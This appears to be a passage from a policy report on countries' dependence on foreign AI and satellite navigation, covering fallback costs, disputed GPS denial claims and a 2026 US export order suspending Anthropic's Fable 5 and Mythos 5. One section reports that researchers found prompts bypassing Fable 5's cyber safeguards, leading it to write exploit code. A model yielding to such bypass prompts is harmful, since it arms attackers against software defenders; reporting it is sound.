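| The supplier raises prices or sells a worse version | A software vendor | Be able to switch between suppliers |
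| The supplier rations access when computing power is short | OPEC | Buy from data centres in several countries, and build some at home |
| The supplier cuts off access altogether | Russia | Keep secure data centres for national security work, and share a fallback developer with allies |

Leicht thinks no country can fully escape the third danger, because running a whole economy on its own models would bankrupt it before the crisis came. He suggests that European allies treat a company like Mistral as their joint fallback. He also warns that a weak national champion can do harm, because politicians who have paid for one will put off negotiating for anything better or force companies to use it. He jokes that French civil servants spend the first five minutes of every meeting logging into a domestic version of Zoom that doesn't work, and then use the phone.

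He called a complete cut-off a "nuclear option" that would ruin the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for a long time. The United States then cut off Fable over a domestic security worry. As Leicht wrote that week, it did not seriously consider the effect on allies, and the prospect of such damage can deter only a government that considers it.

Woodward and Rogoyski put prices on a fallback. Their layered strategy combines negotiated guarantees, stored open-weight models, shared regional computing, training for specialists and ordinary cyber security. For states with little AI capability of their own, they estimate these costs:

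| Element | What it provides | Indicative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for inference | National machines running open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| National models | Open-weight models adapted to local languages and priority fields | Less than $10 million per model |
| Testing and talent | People who can evaluate, adapt and run models | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
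| Control of data | Legal authority over national data, and power to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly legal and administrative |

Woodward and Rogoyski claim only that their estimates are the right order of magnitude, and a rough check supports them. One 64-chip installation for running Kimi K3 would cost about $6 million at Leicht's price per chip. Several of these might serve some ministries and an electricity grid operator, but not a whole economy. Larger efforts cost more. Britain has committed £2 billion to public computing power, and its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws only about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws at least 25 times as much.

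They advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and to practise switching to a locally run model. Much of cyber defence, such as sorting through logs or deciding which software to patch first, does not need the best model. They still call a trailing model "a floor, not parity", because attackers may have better ones.

A small fallback might also improve a country's bargaining position. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) argues that shared computing power makes dependence reversible without ending it. A coalition that can keep its most important systems running through a cut-off has time to negotiate renewed access, instead of having to accept whatever terms it is offered.

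### Promises and open weights

Any deal for access relies on a promise that the American government could later break. Woodward and Rogoyski want published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies, and remedies. But the government that signs the deal also controls the export licences, and it can change its mind quickly. In September 2026 the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). By 11 October it had reversed its request that the companies withhold models from the institute before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*). The request and its reversal concerned safety testing rather than ordinary use, but they changed the terms for one of America's closest allies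 twice in a few weeks.

The usual proposal for holding suppliers to their promises is to make sure they would lose something by breaking them. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, suggests that the EU use access to its market to secure supply commitments before a crisis. Pieter Garicano and Grimm think heavy use of American AI would protect Europe without any treaty, because American companies would fight to keep their customers. They cite Nvidia, which lobbies Washington to let it sell chips to China. But Nvidia has to lobby only because the government restricted its sales to a very large market, so the example also shows the limits of such lobbying.

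Guarantees would probably work better against careless than deliberate denial. A duty to consult allies might well have changed what happened in June 2026, when Washington barely considered them, but it would do much less against a president who wanted to hurt them.

A fallback built on open-weight models has a different weakness, because developers with billions to earn back may stop publishing them. Leicht questions whether China will keep publishing once others depend on it. Governments could also restrict open models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports from July 2026 that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, Nvidia, Mistral and others defended open models in a joint statement that month. In *Europe 2031*, the United States and China both ban open frontier models after a wave of ransomware attacks.

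Kaltheuner replies that with a ban, Beijing would give up its best means of spreading Chinese technology. Weights already downloaded would still work, but they would become outdated, and sooner if the frontier keeps advancing quickly. The shared open model that Luis Garicano and Saa-Requejo want would solve this because the coalition would publish its own weights, but it would have to pay for a new model every year or so. AI latency looks cheaper because its engineers mostly adapt other people's models, but a ban would do it more harm for the same reason.

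### Four disputed questions of fact

Woodward and Rogoyski expect more denials of access, because governments tend to reuse tools they have tried once and Washington now has a standing process for reviewing models before release. Pieter Garicano and Grimm expect later restrictions to be narrower, but that would reassure Europeans only if the restrictions left them out. An order that spares American users is also easier to issue.

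Estimates of the cost of independence run from a few hundred million dollars for a basic fallback to $500 billion for a frontier lab. The gap may widen, because catching up with the frontier is becoming more expensive even as last year's models get easier to build. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of training a frontier model has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016. Meanwhile, better algorithms halve the computing power needed for any fixed level of performance about every eight months.

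Researchers disagree about whether a late or weaker system is still useful. Pieter Garicano and Grimm say the second mover earns nothing, while Luis Garicano and Saa-Requejo think most organisations would hardly notice a six-month delay. Both may be right, because a model that no customer would pay for could still keep a tax office running during a cut-off, but it would not save a trading firm whose rivals had the best one.

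García-Herrero and Dutta think that having an alternative changes how the supplier behaves, and Dylan's interviews offer some support. Some American officials hesitated to extend their jurisdiction over allied equipment because they feared that allies would "design out" American parts. Retaliation apparently did not worry them. Pieter Garicano and Grimm would expect the opposite effect, because a country that buys fewer American models gives American companies less reason to lobby on its behalf.

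## Has satellite navigation ever been denied?

GPS has been in use for more than thirty years, much longer than frontier AI, and through several American wars. Supporters of rival systems often say that Washington has already cut countries off. One denial is beyond dispute, because the US government admitted it and anyone with a good receiver could measure it. The other alleged denials are mostly stories about particular wars, and little evidence supports them.

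### Selective Availability

The undisputed case is Selective Availability, the error that the United States deliberately added to the civilian GPS signal until May 2000. The designers of GPS had expected the civilian code to be accurate to about 100 metres and the encrypted code to about 10. Tests of the first satellites showed a smaller gap between the two, according to the 1995 study from the National Academies Press. The Defense Department then added the error to the civilian signal.

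It did this mainly by making the satellites' clocks appear slightly wrong. An error of 100 nanoseconds makes a satellite seem 30 metres too near or too far. The error had to differ between satellites, because a receiver would have attributed a shared error to its own clock and still found the right position. Military receivers with the right key could remove the error.

Users could also get around the deliberate error without a key. Someone with a receiver at a precisely known position could work out the error in each satellite's signal and broadcast corrections to users nearby. The US Coast Guard ran a service of this kind for ships while another American agency was still adding the error. The government's *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability* (2001) puts the service's accuracy at 1–3 metres and says that it hardly changed when the deliberate error ended.

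The change was large for everyone else. *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability*, another government page, predicted that civilian accuracy would improve from within 100 metres to within 20. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* gives measurements from a reference station in Erlanger, Kentucky, where 95 per cent of positions fell within a radius of 45 metres on 1 May 2000, with the error on, and within 6.3 metres on 3 May, with it off. The station used two frequencies to correct for the atmosphere, so an ordinary handset would have been somewhat less accurate on both days.

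President Clinton's *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000) presented the decision as a benefit to civilian users. At that afternoon's White House *Press Briefing* (2000), officials gave a more military explanation. Arthur Money, an assistant secretary of defense, said the United States would not turn off the error until it had another way to deny GPS to an enemy. The military had been testing ways to block the signal in one region, and the final test succeeded early in 2000. A 1996 presidential directive had allowed until 2006 to end the degradation, but Money said nothing else stood in the way once the tests had succeeded. He refused to explain how the new method worked.

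When a reporter asked whether foreign systems had prompted the decision, James Baker, head of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, said they were "not really a driver". Officials had an obvious motive for saying so, since a conference on radio frequencies was due to start the following week. Still, Money's account fits the dates. In December 1998 he asked the military to plan the change, and he received its recommendation in February 2000, right after the final test.

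The United States kept buying satellites that could add the error. In March 2007 a new advisory board on GPS urged the Pentagon never to use the feature again. Its chairman, the former defense secretary James Schlesinger, could not imagine a scenario in which it had "any credibility today", according to Government Executive's *Pentagon urged not to use ability to degrade GPS signals* (2007). The board also argued that keeping the feature bred mistrust abroad just as foreign alternatives to GPS were emerging, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. That September President Bush agreed to stop buying satellites with the feature, and the White House promised in its *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2007) that the next generation, GPS III, would not have it.

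### The Kargil war, 1999

In May 1999 India discovered that Pakistani troops had occupied mountain outposts above the town of Kargil, in Indian-controlled Kashmir, and the two countries fought there for 74 days. According to a story now common in India, the United States refused the Indian military's request for GPS data on the area. ThePrint, an Indian news site, repeated the story as fact in 2026 and said GPS would have revealed where the Pakistani troops were.

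A GPS receiver works out only its own position, so it can't show where anyone else is. The satellites broadcast the same signals to everyone below them, so Washington has no package of GPS data for a region that it could hand over or withhold.

The story also surfaced late. Inside GNSS's *Legislative Situation in India Regarding Satellite Navigation* attributes it to a Times of India article published on 5 April 2014, nearly fifteen years after the war and a day after India launched one of its own navigation satellites. Brown Pundits' *Kargil War* (2014), a blog post from the same month, reproduces the wording, which does not name an official or date the request. Lele (2016), an analyst at a defence institute in Delhi, wrote that open sources contained no official information about any such denial, only a few media references.

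The best evidence against the story is that the Indian Air Force bombed with the help of GPS during the war, as Lambeth (2012) describes in *Airpower at 18,000’*, a history of the air campaign for the Carnegie Endowment. Only one squadron had receivers when the fighting started. Air Marshal Vinod Patney, who ran the air campaign, recalled that his command bought hand-held sets "from the market" and fitted them in its aircraft. Pilots flew level towards the target's coordinates and released their bombs at a set distance, which let them stay above the range of shoulder-fired missiles. Some MiG-21 pilots bombed at night with a GPS receiver and a stopwatch. The Pakistani air force's director of operations also described GPS-assisted bombing by Indian MiGs, so the account doesn't depend on Indian memories alone.

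If the United States had blocked the civilian signal over Kargil, none of this would have worked. India may have asked for something else, such as keys to the encrypted signal or satellite photographs, and journalists may later have called it GPS data. That is plausible, because India was not an American ally and was under American sanctions for its 1998 nuclear tests. But in that case Washington turned down a new request. The usual claim, that it took away a service India was already using, is unsupported.

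The story is also a doubtful explanation for India's satellite programme. C3S, a Chennai think tank that accepts the story, says the programme's research was approved in May 2006, seven years after the war.

### The Taiwan Strait, 1996

The founding story of China's satellite navigation programme is about the missiles China fired into the sea near Taiwan in March 1996. The earliest traceable source is Chan's South China Morning Post article, *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*. An unnamed retired senior officer told the paper that the first of three missiles hit its target but the army lost track of the other two. He blamed the United States for denying access to GPS. Chan presents this as the first time a senior military official had said so, years after the event, and the claim rests on the officer's word.

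The article may not be fully reliable. It traces the crisis to a proposal by Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, that the two sides deal with each other on a "state-to-state" basis, but Lee did not make that proposal until 1999.

The United States could not have done this with Selective Availability, which could only be applied to the whole world at once. Users across a large part of the Earth would have noticed if the satellites above Taiwan had been switched off. The remaining possibility for deliberate denial is a jammer on a nearby ship or aircraft. The Pentagon had not finished testing its regional method in 1996, but jamming a weak signal does not require very sophisticated equipment. The army could also have lost track of the missiles through a fault of its own, since people on the ground can follow a missile by GPS only if it radios its position back to them, and that link can fail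 for many reasons. The claim is unsupported, though local jamming can't be ruled out.

Another version is set three years earlier, in 1993. EurAsian Times' *“Breathing Fire” After Yinhe Embarrassment, China’s Pledge To Counter U.S. GPS* describes how the Americans blocked GPS on board a Chinese ship because they were suspicious of its cargo for Iran. This account has the same technical problem, because the owner of a broadcast cannot refuse it to a single ship. Someone would have had to jam the ship's receiver from close by.

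### Afghanistan and Iraq

In 2002, claims appeared in the press that the United States had selectively blocked GPS in Afghanistan. They may have grown out of an Air Force spokesman's remark to a reporter in October 2001, in the third week of the campaign against the Taliban. He said the military had demonstrated that it could deny GPS by region when national security was at risk, but he did not say it had done so there.

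The official denials do not fully settle the question. On 17 September 2001, the Interagency GPS Executive Board, which then managed GPS policy, announced that nobody had used Selective Availability since May 2000. Its notice, reproduced in *Special Notices Regarding GPS Selective Availability*, came three weeks before the first air strikes on Afghanistan, so it is not evidence of what happened during them. It also covers only Selective Availability, a deliberate error applied to GPS signals worldwide, and not local jamming.

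In 2010 The Moscow Times reported that Sistema, a Russian conglomerate, had proposed banning devices that used only GPS. The newspaper also said that Washington had switched GPS off for civilians during operations in Iraq. Russo (2010), in *Iraq, Not U.S., Halted GPS Signals*, replied that the operators had never interrupted civilian service since GPS became fully operational in 1995, and that Saddam Hussein's regime had jammed GPS in the Gulf War. Russo directed the American office that coordinates GPS policy, so he was hardly neutral, but he pointed out that millions of civilians had been monitoring and recording the signal continuously and would have seen an interruption.

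This is strong evidence about the satellites but much weaker evidence about jammers, because a jammer in an Afghan valley affects few people, most of them soldiers, and armed forces seldom publish what they jam. The Afghanistan claim is therefore plausible if it means local jamming, although none of the official notices records any. It is almost certainly false if it means that the United States switched off or degraded the satellites' signal there.

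### What American policy allows in wartime

The policy is public. On 21 March 2003, as American forces were invading Iraq, the GPS board stated that the United States could prevent hostile use of GPS inside a "theater of operations" without disrupting civilian use outside it. In 2000, Money had said that if the Americans were fighting in the Balkans, someone in Berlin or Athens would not have a problem. He said the United States would deny the signal only in a conflict where it needed to protect its own or coalition forces.

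Allies have no veto over American decisions about GPS. Lindström and Gasparini (2003), in *The Galileo satellite system and its security implications*, a study for an EU institute, note that the final say on GPS policy rests with the American president. Money likewise described the decision to deny the signal as passing up through the military chain of command to the White House. When the United States ended Selective Availability, the State Department told allies informally beforehand, which Money called "more of that as a notification". Allies had no objections to better accuracy, but they would be much less comfortable with this procedure if the United States were degrading or denying the signal.

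The policy's effect on an ally depends mostly on where the war is. A country far from the fighting should keep its civilian signal, but one inside the theatre could lose it and would then need encrypted receivers, for which Washington controls the keys. An ally in a war that the United States opposed could not count on getting those keys. The policy also explains why Washington objected to an early plan to overlay Galileo's encrypted signal on the US military's M-code, since it could not have jammed Galileo's signal without harming its own.

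In 2022 the Taiwanese politician You Si-kun boasted that Taiwan's Yun Feng cruise missile could reach Beijing. The commentator Lai Yueh-tchienn replied that the missile needed GPS, which the United States would probably shut off in a war because China would demand it (Taipei Times, 2022). A complete shutdown is hard to believe, since American weapons and civilians rely on GPS too. But a narrower version of Lai's worry follows from stated American policy. If American forces jammed the civilian signal around Taiwan to hinder Chinese weapons, a Taiwanese missile with a civilian receiver would also lose it.

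### Jamming, spoofing and a second constellation

Third parties, not the United States, cause most losses of GPS today. Airliners and ships near war zones regularly report missing or false positions. Spoofing can be worse than jamming because a navigator may not notice that a position is false, but will notice that it is missing.

Jamming is easy because the satellites are so far away. The strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. A transmitter 20 km from the receiver is about a thousand times nearer than a GPS satellite, so each watt it sends arrives about a million times stronger than a watt sent in the same way from the satellite. The satellite's signal follows a known pattern, which lets the receiver detect it under a good deal of noise, but strong enough noise will still hide it.

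A second constellation does little to change this. Its satellites are also very far away, and noise in the band that Galileo and other systems share with GPS blocks them all. They share that band partly so that one cheap antenna can pick up several systems. Receivers that also use other frequencies are harder to jam, but an attacker can add transmitters to block those too. A second system helps more against spoofing, because the receiver can notice a disagreement unless the attacker imitates both systems consistently.

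Galileo's open signal now includes authentication, which deals with part of the spoofing problem. The satellite sends its navigation message with a short code computed from the message and a secret key. Some seconds later it publishes the key, and the receiver repeats the computation to check the code. A spoofer who wants to change the message needs the key before its release, because once the key is public the receiver no longer accepts messages that use it.

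The receiver must also check that the key is genuine. The operator makes a long chain of keys, computing each from the one before with a one-way function, and releases them in reverse order. Anyone can apply the function to a newly released key and confirm that it gives the previously released one, but nobody can run the function backwards to predict the next key.

Authentication cannot stop jamming. It also proves only that the message is genuine, while a receiver calculates distance from the time the signal arrives. An attacker can record real signals and rebroadcast them with a slight delay, so that every message passes the check but the receiver calculates the wrong position. Encrypted signals like M-code or Galileo's government service make this harder, but enough noise will jam them too.

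### Iran's reported turn to BeiDou

Iran's case shows how people confuse these protections. The Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation's *Bogus claim in Al Jazeera* quotes an account that, during Iran's war with Israel in June 2025, the defenders deflected GPS-guided Iranian drones and missiles, partly by feeding them false coordinates. In March 2026 Al Jazeera reported rumours that Iran had turned to China's BeiDou to aim at Israeli and American targets. It also quoted the military analyst Patricia Marins, who called BeiDou's military signal "essentially unjammable".

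Todd Humphreys, who studies jamming and spoofing at the University of Texas, rejected that description. In the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Fact-Checking Misleading Claim that China’s BeiDou is “Unjammable”* (2026), he doubted that BeiDou has "some magical remedy" for spoofing, since it is subject to the same physics as every other system. He added that BeiDou's large number of satellites does not in itself help, because their signals interfere slightly with one another. He would not be surprised if Iranian drones and missiles used BeiDou, but he would be more surprised if China had given Iran the military codes.

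Iran's switch to BeiDou is plausible but not established. If Iran uses only BeiDou's open signals, its enemies can jam and spoof them much as they did with GPS. The switch would protect Iran against an American decision to degrade GPS, but according to the account quoted, that was not the problem in 2025. If China has supplied the military codes, it can presumably stop supplying new ones.

### The effects of an unused power

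The only documented case of the United States denying GPS is the error it added to the civilian signal worldwide until 2000, which affected American civilians as much as foreigners. None of the stories about India, China or Afghanistan is backed by a document showing that Washington cut off GPS to a particular country. The clearest refusal of a satellite service to a named government came from the EU, which shut Britain out of Galileo's encrypted signal when Britain left the Union.

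The American ability to deny GPS still gave other countries a reason to build their own systems. Chan reports that Chinese officers had said on various occasions that China needed its own system because Washington could deny access to GPS. These statements are better evidence of their motives than the missile story, because the risk of denial would be a reason to build even if nothing had happened in 1996. S. Ramakrishnan, who directed one of India's main space centres, similarly said that some countries "can deny you the service in times of conflict". CAPS (2021), an Indian air-power think tank, goes further and credits the American ability to deny GPS with spurring the Soviet Union, the EU and China to build. That explanation is too simple for the Soviet Union's Cold War programme. People who run or promote satellite programmes also have an interest in stressing the danger of denial.

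American reassurance did not remove the worry, partly because the officials who announced the end of Selective Availability said at the same briefing that the United States could now block GPS by region. The EU launched Galileo's development phase less than two years later, in March 2002. By 2007, when Washington decided to stop buying satellites that could add the deliberate error, Europe and China were already building their own systems. Ending the worldwide error did not address the fear of losing the signal in a regional war, and the United States has never offered to give up its ability to jam the signal.

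## Has access to frontier AI been denied?

The US commerce secretary ordered a denial of access to frontier AI in a letter of 12 June 2026. Bloomberg published the letter four days later, and the company that received it described how it responded. The order covered two models from one American firm, and the government withdrew it on 30 June. But its legal basis was new, and American officials later claimed a larger say over who gets the newest models.

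### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic was already limiting who could use this family of models. In April it announced Claude Mythos, which was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it to only about 50 organisations. They were to use it to repair their own systems, under a programme called Project Glasswing. On 2 June Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026).

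A week later Anthropic released two versions of a newer model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as one underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that might help a cyberattack. It released Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to Glasswing partners.

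Three days after the release, Anthropic received a letter in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told it to apply for a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its older ones running.

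Lutnick did not explain the security concern. Anthropic later traced it to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found prompts that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same exploit task to eight other models, and all of them succeeded, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the order denied foreign hackers little that they could not get elsewhere.

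Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for export controls, told Congress in July that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House first. He said evaluating such risks was the job of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

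The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 companies and institutions. Anthropic described the first group to regain access as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the letter. Foreign members of Glasswing waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government.

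Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also stops harmless coding requests more often and passes them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to important new models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research.

### Export law and a running service

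Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to American firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. It does not have to publish them, and Kessler told Congress that, unlike ordinary licence applications, they don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Officials responsible for relations with allies may therefore have had no formal chance to object.

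For its authority, the letter cites a section of a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on items that might end up with the military intelligence services of particular countries, such as China and Russia. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, finds some factual basis for the worry about military intelligence use, given the hacking abilities reported for these models. But the firm knows of no earlier case in which Commerce used these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

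The bigger novelty was treating the use of a model as an export. American law counts some transfers inside the United States as exports. If a company shows controlled source code to a French engineer in its California office, for example, that is a "deemed export" to France. But a deemed export requires a release of technology or source code, and someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer, not the weights or the code.

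The department itself had long taken the narrower view. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote use of cloud software was not an export as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the government might have defended itself, most likely by arguing that access gradually gives the technology away because rivals can train their own models on the answers (distillation). The essay finds a close parallel in the deemed export rules for ordinary software, which exclude object code, the form of a program that a machine runs, even though an engineer can recover the source code from it with enough effort. It is hard to see why distillation, which is equally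 laborious, should be treated differently.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested another legal basis for control, which is that a single answer from a model could count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. But Lutnick's letter named no such items and restricted the models as a whole.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, citing a new evaluation of the risks, so he did not have to concede anything about his powers. Even if a court eventually found such an order unlawful, the ruling would do little to help a foreign hospital or ministry that had already lost access. Anthropic publicly disagreed with this order but obeyed it the same evening.

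### What users lost in 19 days

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but they had had it for only three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access, but it gives no example of work that stopped.

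Substitutes were easy to find. Customers could go back to Opus 4.8, which they had used the week before, or buy OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Those who wanted a supplier outside American jurisdiction had to accept a weaker model. Even Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral and stood to gain from the situation, wrote that week that "we do not yet own the best language models", according to The Next Web.

The loss of Mythos 5 may have been more serious, since Anthropic says no other model is as good at finding and exploiting software flaws. More than 170 technology executives warned in an open letter that the order deprived defenders of their strongest tools. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the order had stunted the cyber capabilities of allies around the world.

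Reports from the allies suggest a smaller loss. In South Korea, Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix, SK Telecom and the national internet security agency had joined Glasswing about ten days earlier. They had login credentials but had not begun active use, according to *US export controls on Mythos put South Korea's Project Glasswing membership in jeopardy* (Shin, 2026). Japan was still setting up a place to test the model. Germany had never had access, and the European Commission had been asking Anthropic for it for weeks.

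The damage was small partly because the order came soon after release. If it had come a year after release, when banks and government offices had built their work around the model, it would have done much more harm, even if it had still lasted only 19 days.

### How allied governments responded

Britain asked for an exemption and Washington refused, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). The refusal was striking because Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

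Two days after the letter, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation", but that countries would be doing something wrong if they did not now diversify. Gillies and Ma (2026), in *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI models*, report that he linked the episode to Canada's wider effort to depend less on American trade. He had already been calling for a coalition of middle powers that would share computing resources.

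The French were angrier. Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced on 16 June that civil servants would get a tool based on Mistral's technology, and that the domestic intelligence agency had chosen a French company, ChapsVision, to replace the American software firm Palantir. "France must have its own tools," he said, as quoted in Bergen and Nussbaum's *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*. Palantir replied that its contract, renewed in late 2025 for several years, was still in force. Officials can hardly have arranged either change in the four days since the letter, so the directive probably influenced the timing of the announcement more than the decisions themselves.

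President Macron seemed to want both independence and access. On 17 June, at the G7 summit he was hosting in Evian, he said Europeans would not buy models from companies if someone could "just flip the switch" overnight. The same day, he met the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI and led talks on getting the most advanced models to other countries through trusted partners, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026).

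Germany's interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, warned that countries unable to shape the technology could "very quickly" find themselves "among the victims". DPA's *Minister* (2026) reported that he thought Europe would do better to develop similar capabilities than to rely on partners and friends. South Korea's science ministry said it was calmly establishing the facts, but its minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said on 18 June that the country's own technological capabilities were "more important than ever", according to Bloomingbit.

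Japan reacted differently. In the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026), Katayama said that a suspension of testing was "not necessarily a major issue", because the tests were only just starting. She was more worried that Anthropic had released the models at all, since three days of global availability might have raised the risk of cyberattacks, and she wanted an explanation from Washington. She said that if the United States was going to control what others could see, it would be enough for Japan to be treated on a most-favoured basis. Japan was already among the first in line for access, and its response shows that an ally may want the United States to restrict a dangerous model as long as the restriction applies to others.

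### Other restrictions on AI and digital services

The directive is the clearest case of its kind, but governments and companies had already restricted AI and other digital services for quite different reasons.

| Restriction | Who decided | Who lost access or faced limits |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe's planned withdrawal from Venezuela, 2019 | Adobe, to comply with US sanctions | Customers in Venezuela |
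| Bans on users in China, from 2024 | OpenAI, Anthropic | Users in China; for Anthropic, also Chinese-owned firms elsewhere |
| AI diffusion rule, January 2025 | US government | Most countries, to different degrees |
| Sanctions on a French judge, from 2025 | US government | One person |
| Limited access to Mythos, from April 2026 | Anthropic, with the White House | Nearly everyone, American or foreign |
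| June 2026 directive | US Commerce Department | Foreigners by order; Americans as a side effect |
| Limited first release of GPT-5.6, June 2026 | OpenAI, at the government's request | Everyone outside a small approved group |

The AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, was the most systematic attempt to decide which countries could have advanced AI. It limited exports of AI chips and of the weights of the most powerful closed models, and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, could import chips fairly freely. Countries under American arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, could get almost none. The rest, including India and Poland, faced caps. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, which it said would have stifled American innovation.

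The same administration's directive was cruder than the diffusion rule. It made no distinction between countries, so a Canadian needed the same licence as a Russian. It also applied to people who only wanted to send questions to a server in America, whereas the diffusion rule had controlled copies of the weights.

The White House influenced foreign access to Mythos before it used export law. It opposed a plan to give the preview version to about 70 more organisations, and Anthropic reportedly told the European Commission to seek permission from Washington, according to TeckNexus' *Anthropic Mythos Model*, which relies partly on the Wall Street Journal. Katayama said on 2 June that Japan had agreed its participation with the US Treasury. Withholding the preview was also a denial, in the sense that a supplier and its government refused a service, but it caused less of a stir because those refused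 had never had access.

AI companies also exclude customers on their own initiative. OpenAI blocked developers in China from its API in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic said it would refuse to serve companies more than half owned by firms from China or other places where it does not sell, wherever those companies operate. Neither measure targeted a middle power, but Anthropic's policy shows that a supplier with time to prepare can sort business customers by ownership.

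Europeans who worry about a "kill switch" often mention other kinds of software. A note published that month by the official French AI and Digital Council, *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), gives two examples. One is Adobe, which it says suspended its services in Venezuela in October 2019 after an order from President Trump. This example is weaker than it looks because Adobe obtained an American licence before the end of October and kept its main products available. The other is Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, who has been under American sanctions since 2025 and can no longer use American digital services. His case is closer to what Europeans fear, since the United States was punishing an official for his work, but sanctions on one person show little about whether it would cut off a country.

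### Government review of new models since July

On 2 June, ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed an executive order asking for a voluntary review system. Developers could give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before its release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. In an early test of the system, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group whose participation it had disclosed to the government, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had wanted to open it to everyone that day. The administration approved a broad launch in early July, according to the Center for American Progress.

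The review is nominally voluntary. At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward, and he replied that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Other labs have also seen Anthropic lose its best product for 19 days, which gives them a strong reason to comply.

By August several companies had agreed to a framework for these reviews, but the administration did not plan to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model counts as "covered", and the tests for this may be classified. A foreign government planning to rely on next year's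 American models therefore cannot tell from any published rule whether or when it will get them.

Allies have meanwhile sought access case by case. In early July the European Commission was still negotiating access to Mythos and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. An EU delegation was in the United States to settle the scope of a regular dialogue on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The US Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, and that autumn's dispute over testing by Britain's AI Security Institute showed how quickly an ally's terms could change. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for the Canadian developer Cohere, said governments' attitude to American AI was that they would build around what they couldn't work with.

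### A revoked service or a safety recall?

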